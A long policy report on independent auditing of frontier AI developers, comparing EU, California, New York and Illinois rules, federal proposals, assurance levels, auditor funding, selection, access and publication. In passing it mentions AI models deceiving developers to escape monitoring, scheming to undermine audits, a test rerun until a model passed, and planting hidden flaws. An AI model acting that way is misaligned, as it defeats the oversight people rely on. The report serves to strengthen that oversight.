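The Code requires signatories to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. For example, they must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in response to a Commission request.

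### What California and New York punish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to assess that risk. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put these summaries in a system card.

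Under SB 53, a company could comply by writing that it involved no outsiders. The law doesn't require a company to name its evaluators, describe their access or publish their findings. An earlier version of the bill included third-party assessments, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not.

SB 53 is stricter about redactions. A company may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted original for five years. These rules apply only to documents that the company publishes to comply with the law. They would not have let METR and Redwood disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary of their summer pilot.

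Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company could rely on that exemption in a case like Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which overlooked the contractor platforms that had no biological filters. A court would still have to decide whether the omission was reasonable.

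Selective wording is harder to punish than a false number. Anthropic said publicly that its research was "not yet" twice as fast, which was true as a best guess but left out the company's doubts. To punish the omission, the state would have to prove that it was materially misleading and that the statement concerned catastrophic risk, not just the pace of research.

Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic earned $1 million about every two hours in 2025, so the fine alone would hardly deter a large developer from hiding a problem that could delay a launch. A public lawsuit accusing the developer of lying about safety could cost it far more in lost customers.

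Employees are the people most likely to discover that a company has lied. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who sues after being punished has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report.

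SB 53 does not include outside assessors among the people to whom these employees may report. An OpenAI employee who knew that colleagues had rerun a test until the model passed could have a protected right to tell the attorney general, but not to tell Apollo. Late changes to the bill removed protection for contractors, although tens of thousands of them had access to the platforms where Anthropic's filters were off.

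The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is similar to California's law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The amended text, the Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same ban on misleading statements, exception for good faith and duty to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

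The RAISE Act began as a much stronger bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill lost compulsory audits, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and fines of up to $30 million. It also lost its whistleblower protections, because the office of its sponsor, Alex Bores, thought existing labour law already covered most of the same conduct. The new state office that will oversee the law can still add reporting requirements.

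Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that may exclude some of the most important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" in December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The legal total includes the training of any earlier model the developer built on, so some of these models may still count. If a model doesn't count, the ban on misleading statements about frontier models may not apply to claims about it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

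### Why Waymo's figures are easier to check

The driverless taxi company Waymo also publishes flattering statistics about its own safety. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo has as much interest in a good result as an AI developer does, but outsiders can check much more of its evidence.

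Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it publishes data on individual crashes. Researchers can compare this data with Waymo's own crash count. Leaving out a serious crash would also be risky, because the police, an insurer or the other driver would probably know about it.

Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, was penalized for misreporting a 2023 crash in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA. It later admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty. The fines were small, but the company also lost its permit to run driverless cars in California.

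Outsiders can't fully check Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers using mandatory reports alone. The federal rules don't require companies to report how many miles they drive, so a researcher who wants to calculate a crash rate has to get the mileage from another source, usually Waymo. The human benchmark also involves judgement, since the roads must be comparable and many minor crashes are never reported to the police.

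Readers can calculate how much these choices matter. Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes for every 100 expected of human drivers over the same distance, or 82% fewer. If that benchmark was too high and the true human figure was 80, Waymo's advantage would fall to about 78%. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear.

Crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted, so these events would not have changed its crash rate.

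Outsiders will learn much less from SB 53's incident reports than from the crash data. Most of the events companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, though a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 probably would not have qualified. The reports are also exempt from public records law, and California will publish only a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

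Even full reporting couldn't produce a statistic like Waymo's for the most serious AI risks. Waymo's cars have had enough crashes for people to calculate a rate. A developer whose models have never caused a catastrophe may only have been lucky, so readers need evidence from inside the company to judge whether the models are safe. This is the main argument for compulsory audits.

### Should audits be compulsory?

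Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three U.S. states' laws and finds that only Illinois requires audits. Under the Illinois law, as described in National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have proven expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

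Supporters of mandatory audits can point out that a company expecting a damaging verdict can now refuse an audit, and that careful companies bear costs that careless ones avoid. A legal duty removes both problems. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the change as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work.

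Some of the largest developers support the law. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had representatives at the signing, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill. Both companies already work with outside assessors, so a duty that also binds their competitors would burden them relatively little.

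TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The concern is fair because two competent assessors can disagree about how dangerous a model is, and a company could face penalties because of one auditor's opinion. An auditor can judge more objectively whether the company ran a test it had promised, but readers learn less about the risk from that.

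The Illinois law leans towards the more objective kind of audit, which creates a danger of box-ticking. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for a month before release but once stops after three weeks, while another promises only "appropriate testing" and spends two days on it. The first has broken its promise and the second may pass, so companies would have a reason to promise less. A company could also follow its framework perfectly and still manage its risks poorly, since the best framework that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 earned only about a third of the marks.

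Gujarat's compulsory audits were unreliable while factories chose and paid their auditors, and AI developers will also hire their own auditors under the Illinois law. The law's ban on financial conflicts may exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear how it would apply to one who wants to be rehired the next year.

There may also be too few qualified people. If eight developers each needed an audit of five subjects, and each subject took as much work as METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, the audits would require about 1,760 working weeks a year, or 38 people working full-time. That is more than METR's entire staff. The EU Code excuses companies from outside assessment if they search for a qualified assessor and find none. This is reasonable while assessors are scarce, but it means that the riskiest new models could reach the market without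 an outside test.

A fixed deadline could attract more assessors, because firms can hire and train staff once they know that customers will need them in 2028. California is trying to make these firms easier to trust. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed two laws in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency.

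Illinois could reduce the shortage by accepting narrow audits at first, but readers would then need to know how narrow they were. A published report that lists what the auditor did not examine would be more useful than one that only declares the company compliant.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, outside assessment, and an independent board committee that receives the results.

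Under the third layer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This goes beyond testing a finished model, because a proper assessment would require access to internal systems. But the clause doesn't specify how much access the outsider must have, how often it must carry out assessments or whether it may publish anything. A company could arguably satisfy the clause with a short confidential review.

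No part of the accord is enforceable. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord adds no regulatory requirements, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, though the companies will meet to develop standards. OpenAI has linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to the accord, so the promise may have had some effect.

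State law could make the promise riskier to break. If a large developer told the public that an independent evaluator had checked its safeguards when none had, it might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban would be harder to apply to a company that skipped the evaluation and said nothing about it. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering it.

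### Federal proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring outside assessment of advanced AI models. The nearest federal equivalent is a voluntary government review. In June, Trump signed an executive order that gives the government up to 30 days to examine powerful models before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, but industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the rules for these reviews by August but would not say whether they would publish them. So if a company announces that its model has been through a review, readers can't easily tell what that means.

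Several legislative proposals are competing. *The Great American AI Act* (2026) is a June discussion draft from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, making the quality of safety assessments much less important.

The most disputed proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that leaked. The blogger thezvi describes it as a variation on the proposed Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The main objection is that it would pre-empt, or override, significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, acknowledged that the draft had good provisions. But he argued that it seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments, and that the federal government would face an extremely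 high bar to block one itself. thezvi was not sure the bill would be better than passing nothing.

In his reply to Calvin, Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but defended the company's record. He wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and had wanted a stronger version. In June he had also publicly called for the government to have the power to block model releases. These points count in Anthropic's favour, but they don't answer the objection to the wording of the draft.

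Pre-emption appeals to companies because they would have one set of rules to follow instead of several. Whether it would benefit readers of safety assessments depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress overrode those laws before 2028 without requiring audits itself, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit took place.

Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" judged in November that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but such legislation would still need Trump's signature.

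## Which arrangements could combine deep access with independence?

A law can require a company to be audited without settling who chooses the auditor, who pays it, or what it may see and publish. Reformers have proposed separate remedies for these problems, but most work poorly alone. An auditor with full access may still soften its report to win the next contract, and guaranteeing its pay does not ensure that it sees enough.

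### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state how far readers can rely on it. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for this and roughly estimate the cost of each.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Likely to catch | Could miss | Feasible by (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box use of several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to elicit; rules that staff ignore; deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
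| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; past incidents; interviews across departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
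| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, it might confirm that it reproduced the company's own tests and that staff followed the rules for releasing the model. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusions rather than the quality of the company's safeguards, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that those safeguards are poor.

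Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of frontier AI and, as a near-term goal, level 2 for those closest to the state of the art. They think level 4 might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Level 1 was a safe prediction, because METR had already completed such a review in 2025. Level 2 has arrived late and only in part. METR's eleven-week study of research acceleration at Anthropic, which ended in October 2026, used interviews and internal records, as a level 2 audit would, but covered only one question. A full audit would also repeat some of the company's safety tests, examine how it makes decisions about releases, and check that the model on sale is the one the auditor examined. No outside project completed at Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026 did all of this.

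Working inside a company did not guarantee enough access either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

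METR's continuing work at Anthropic resembles level 3 in duration but lacks most of its other features. Level 3 requires several accredited auditors, white-box access to every model, and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports. The early 2027 forecast assumed that significant investment would begin soon, and it now looks too optimistic.

The delay is worrying because the models keep improving. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months from being able to scheme well enough to undermine an audit. Auditors may need the methods of levels 3 and 4 before those methods are ready.

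### Who should pay?

Audits would be cheap for the largest developers. If eight of them each needed $5 million of auditing a year, the total would be $40 million. For Anthropic, $5 million would have been about 0.1% of its 2025 revenue. Paying auditors without giving developers influence over them is harder than finding the money.

Financial auditors often limit how much they earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor with eight equal clients would get 12.5% of its fees from each, so it would already break the stricter limit. Brundage and colleagues therefore discuss ways to stop auditors from depending directly on the companies they audit:

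| Source of the money | Who would have to agree | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary fund that developers share | The developers | They could stop paying, and careless ones might never join |
| A compulsory levy, with an independent administrator | Lawmakers | Companies could lobby for a low levy or a friendly administrator |
| A levy that a regulator collects and spends | Lawmakers and the regulator | A new government could cut the budget or change its priorities |
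| Insurers | Insurers, and developers that want cover | Insurers have little reason to investigate harms that their policies exclude |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. The fund would be quick to set up, but it would depend on its contributors for continued funding. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has the same weakness. Meta can't take back the $130 million it initially put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board relies on Meta for more.

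Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy. They cite the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their products. Larger developers would pay more, and part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto spending from that reserve, so an unwelcome finding could lead to further tests even if they all opposed it.

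Having insurers pay auditors is attractive because insurers lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk, but this incentive applies only to risks they can afford to cover.

Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these arrangements because there is little evidence about how well they work. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards an alternative to developers hiring their own auditors. By December, even Illinois's audit law still left the hiring to developers.

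Even advocates of independent auditing find it hard to avoid money with ties to the industry. Brundage co-founded a research institute to promote audits, and according to his *The Launch of AVERI*, its donors include AIUC and several current and former employees of leading AI companies. No single donor provides most of the budget, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have offered the institute free credits for their models.

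### Who should choose the auditor?

A levy would not protect auditors' independence if they still relied on the company to choose them again. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have the fund's administrator both assign and pay auditors, and would give companies and auditors no role in governing the fund. Random assignment was also among the reforms that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors report more truthfully.

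Auditors would qualify only for particular kinds of work. An organisation qualified to assess AI tutors for schools, for example, would not automatically be allowed to assess AI models' hacking skills. This is sensible, but it leaves fewer candidates for each audit. If only two organisations could assess biological risks, a developer would know that one of them would be its auditor and could try to win favour with both beforehand.

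Assigning auditors to companies would take time, because each new auditor has to learn how the company works. Companies would also have to reveal their secrets to an organisation they had not chosen, so most would probably agree only if the law required it.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense, and either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer. An AI regulator could adopt a similar compromise, letting companies choose their auditors for routine work but appointing one itself after a serious incident. This would need fewer auditors, but the regulator would first have to learn of the incident.

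Assigning auditors also does not remove the social ties between evaluators and developers' staff. An auditor picked at random from the same social circle would not bring a different view of the risks.

### What may the auditor publish?

Evaluators have begun to standardise the terms of their work. METR, RAND, SecureBio, Transluce and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and planned to release a standard for independent evaluations at its launch event. According to Brundage and colleagues, this standard, AEF-1, covers:

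- who carried out the evaluation, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence;
- the scope of the work and the limits on access;
- any restrictions on publication;
- payment, which must not depend on the result;
- the evaluator's freedom to choose its own methods.

AEF-1 is easy to adopt because an evaluator and a company can write it into their contract without waiting for a law. But a company can refuse, and disclosing a veto to readers leaves it in place. Brundage, whose staff helped to write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one that would specify, for instance, when auditors should receive information about training.

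Charnock and colleagues want evaluators inside AI companies to publish detailed reports at least every three months. As in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would tell readers whether redactions affected its conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. This would take up its staff's time and make any rejection of advice public.

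Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's description of what was missing. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose sending the full report to an oversight body and publishing a statement in a fixed format that gives the scope, result and limitations. Such a body could have read METR's 100 pages on research acceleration at Anthropic and judged whether the redactions were fair. Lawmakers would probably have to create the body, and a leak from it could expose several companies' secrets.

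Rules about redactions do not cover misleading wording. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors compare companies' public and private documents. METR discovered through such a comparison how much doubt lay behind Anthropic's statement that its research was "not yet" twice as fast.

### When a company refuses access

An auditor can draw an adverse inference, which means counting an unexplained refusal against the company. Financial auditors already follow a related rule and must qualify their opinion or decline to give one if they can't get enough evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise make "insufficient evidence" a valid result, so that a company could not get a clean report by withholding documents.

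How strongly a refusal suggests a problem depends on how often companies also refuse access to safe systems. Suppose auditors ask for sensitive records on all 1,000 systems in the earlier example, 200 of which have a serious problem. If companies refuse for 120 of the 200 faulty systems and 120 of the 800 safe ones, a refusal raises the chance of a problem from 20% to 50%. If they refuse equally often for safe and faulty systems, the chance stays at 20%.

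An arbitrator could make refusals more informative by separating good reasons from bad ones. If it accepted the company's reasons for 108 of the safe systems and 40 of the faulty ones, that would leave unjustified refusals for 12 safe systems and 80 faulty ones. A system with an unjustified refusal would therefore have an 87% chance of being faulty.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for settling disputes over auditors' access, drawing on EU rules on researchers' access to data from large online platforms. The auditor records in advance which questions it will ask and what evidence it needs, and an oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate. A company that objects must suggest an alternative, such as a summary of a document, and an arbitrator then makes a binding decision. Contracts could provide for arbitration without a new law, but only if companies were willing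 to accept rulings against them. Arbitration would also cause delays, during which the company might release the model.

An auditor can draw an adverse inference only if it knows that something is missing. To find hidden training runs, Brundage and colleagues suggest checking how a company has used its computing power. If an auditor can account for 97% of it, a hidden run can't have used more than the other 3%. They also propose rewards for employees who reveal that a company has misled its auditors.

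### Keeping secrets safe

Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders can see sensitive material more safely at a company's offices than remotely, because the company controls the building and the equipment. Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat factories. A company can vet evaluators, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated projects and limit what they take home. These measures take staff time, and heavy supervision could discourage employees from speaking freely.

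Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report on a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they rated the security risks of different kinds of access. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Querying the model was among the least risky, but no kind of access was free of risk.

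Every kind of access becomes riskier when passwords are stolen or accounts stay open after a project ends. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts. Automatic expiry might have limited the three-week theft of METR's credits in March 2026. The developer would be responsible for the technical controls and would share responsibility for most of the procedural and contractual ones with the evaluator.

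The framework is a useful list of precautions, though its ratings rest mainly on expert judgement because there have been few structured evaluations to learn from. Google supported the project. The taskforce did not consider access by government regulators. It also didn't try to define how much access an evaluator needs, so a company could adopt every control and still refuse to share its training data.

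Secure computing environments could let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and keep the auditor's questions hidden from the company. Brundage and colleagues describe trials of this method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A developer might use one to prove a fact about its model, but the method is not yet efficient enough to use at scale.

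These technical methods work best when the auditor already knows what to ask. On-site auditors are still worth using alongside them, because they may learn something unexpected from an engineer.

### Who checks the auditors?

Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Governments have at least begun to offer guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, presents third-party evaluators as crucial to trust in advanced AI. The network's ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.

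Accreditation would need to test skill as well as check qualifications. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic laboratories, where examiners can add test cases to ordinary work without telling staff. An AI accreditor could plant a known flaw in a model and give the model to ten teams. If six found the flaw, readers would have a rough estimate of d, the chance that an assessor notices a serious problem, for that kind of flaw. Accreditors would have to keep designing new flaws, or teams would train for the old ones.

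Auditors also need supervision after they qualify. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of firms that audit public companies. The US government created this nonprofit after the Enron scandal, and public companies and brokers fund it through fees. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could check an audit by giving another auditor the same access and comparing the results.

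Lawmakers would have to give an overseer of AI auditors its powers. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reviews of audit quality. They estimated in January that organisations specialising in testing frontier AI probably employed only a few hundred people full-time. An overseer would compete with auditors for these people, and might miss the same problems auditors do. Training academics as part-time auditors could help, as could appointing board members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

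Several states have started with only part of this system. California's new framework for verification organisations doesn't require developers to hire one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result to support their defence in civil cases. The legal benefit encourages companies to take part, but also to choose a lenient verifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits would make almost everyone worse off.

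### Private, government or public scrutiny

With the right laws, government inspectors could demand access without worrying about losing a client. They can also use classified information, which helps them judge whether a model would be useful to someone building a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, so a government can assemble a much larger team than METR's. But governments often pay less than the AI industry, and a government may be lenient with companies it wants to succeed.

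Private auditors can pay more and adapt faster, but they depend more on companies' cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum describes a system in which developers decide when to bring in outsiders, and how deeply to involve them, based on how useful they expect the tests to be. This avoids wasting scarce experts on low-risk models, but it also lets the company decide which of its own claims need checking.

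A mixed system would use private auditors under public supervision. The proposed Frontier Act, for example, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the US Department of Commerce. Official approval is not enough, since the credit rating agencies had it before 2008 and still overrated risky mortgage securities. A mixed system is the most promising of the three if it changes who chooses and pays the auditor, because it can then combine legal access with private expertise.

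Others would rather have companies and evaluators publish more, so that anyone can check their work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department responsible for science and industry, argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default and help others repeat their evaluations where feasible. This is close to the "evidence transparency" that Cotra favours, and it costs much less than an audit.

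Brundage and colleagues reply that transparency alone is not enough, because many important details must stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. Their argument is much less convincing for ordinary test methods and scores than for hazardous details.

Publication and auditing can also make up for each other's weaknesses. If a company published the methods and results of 50 safety tests, outside researchers could repeat many of them on the public model. They could not tell whether the company had left out the results of another 30 tests, but an auditor with access to its records could.
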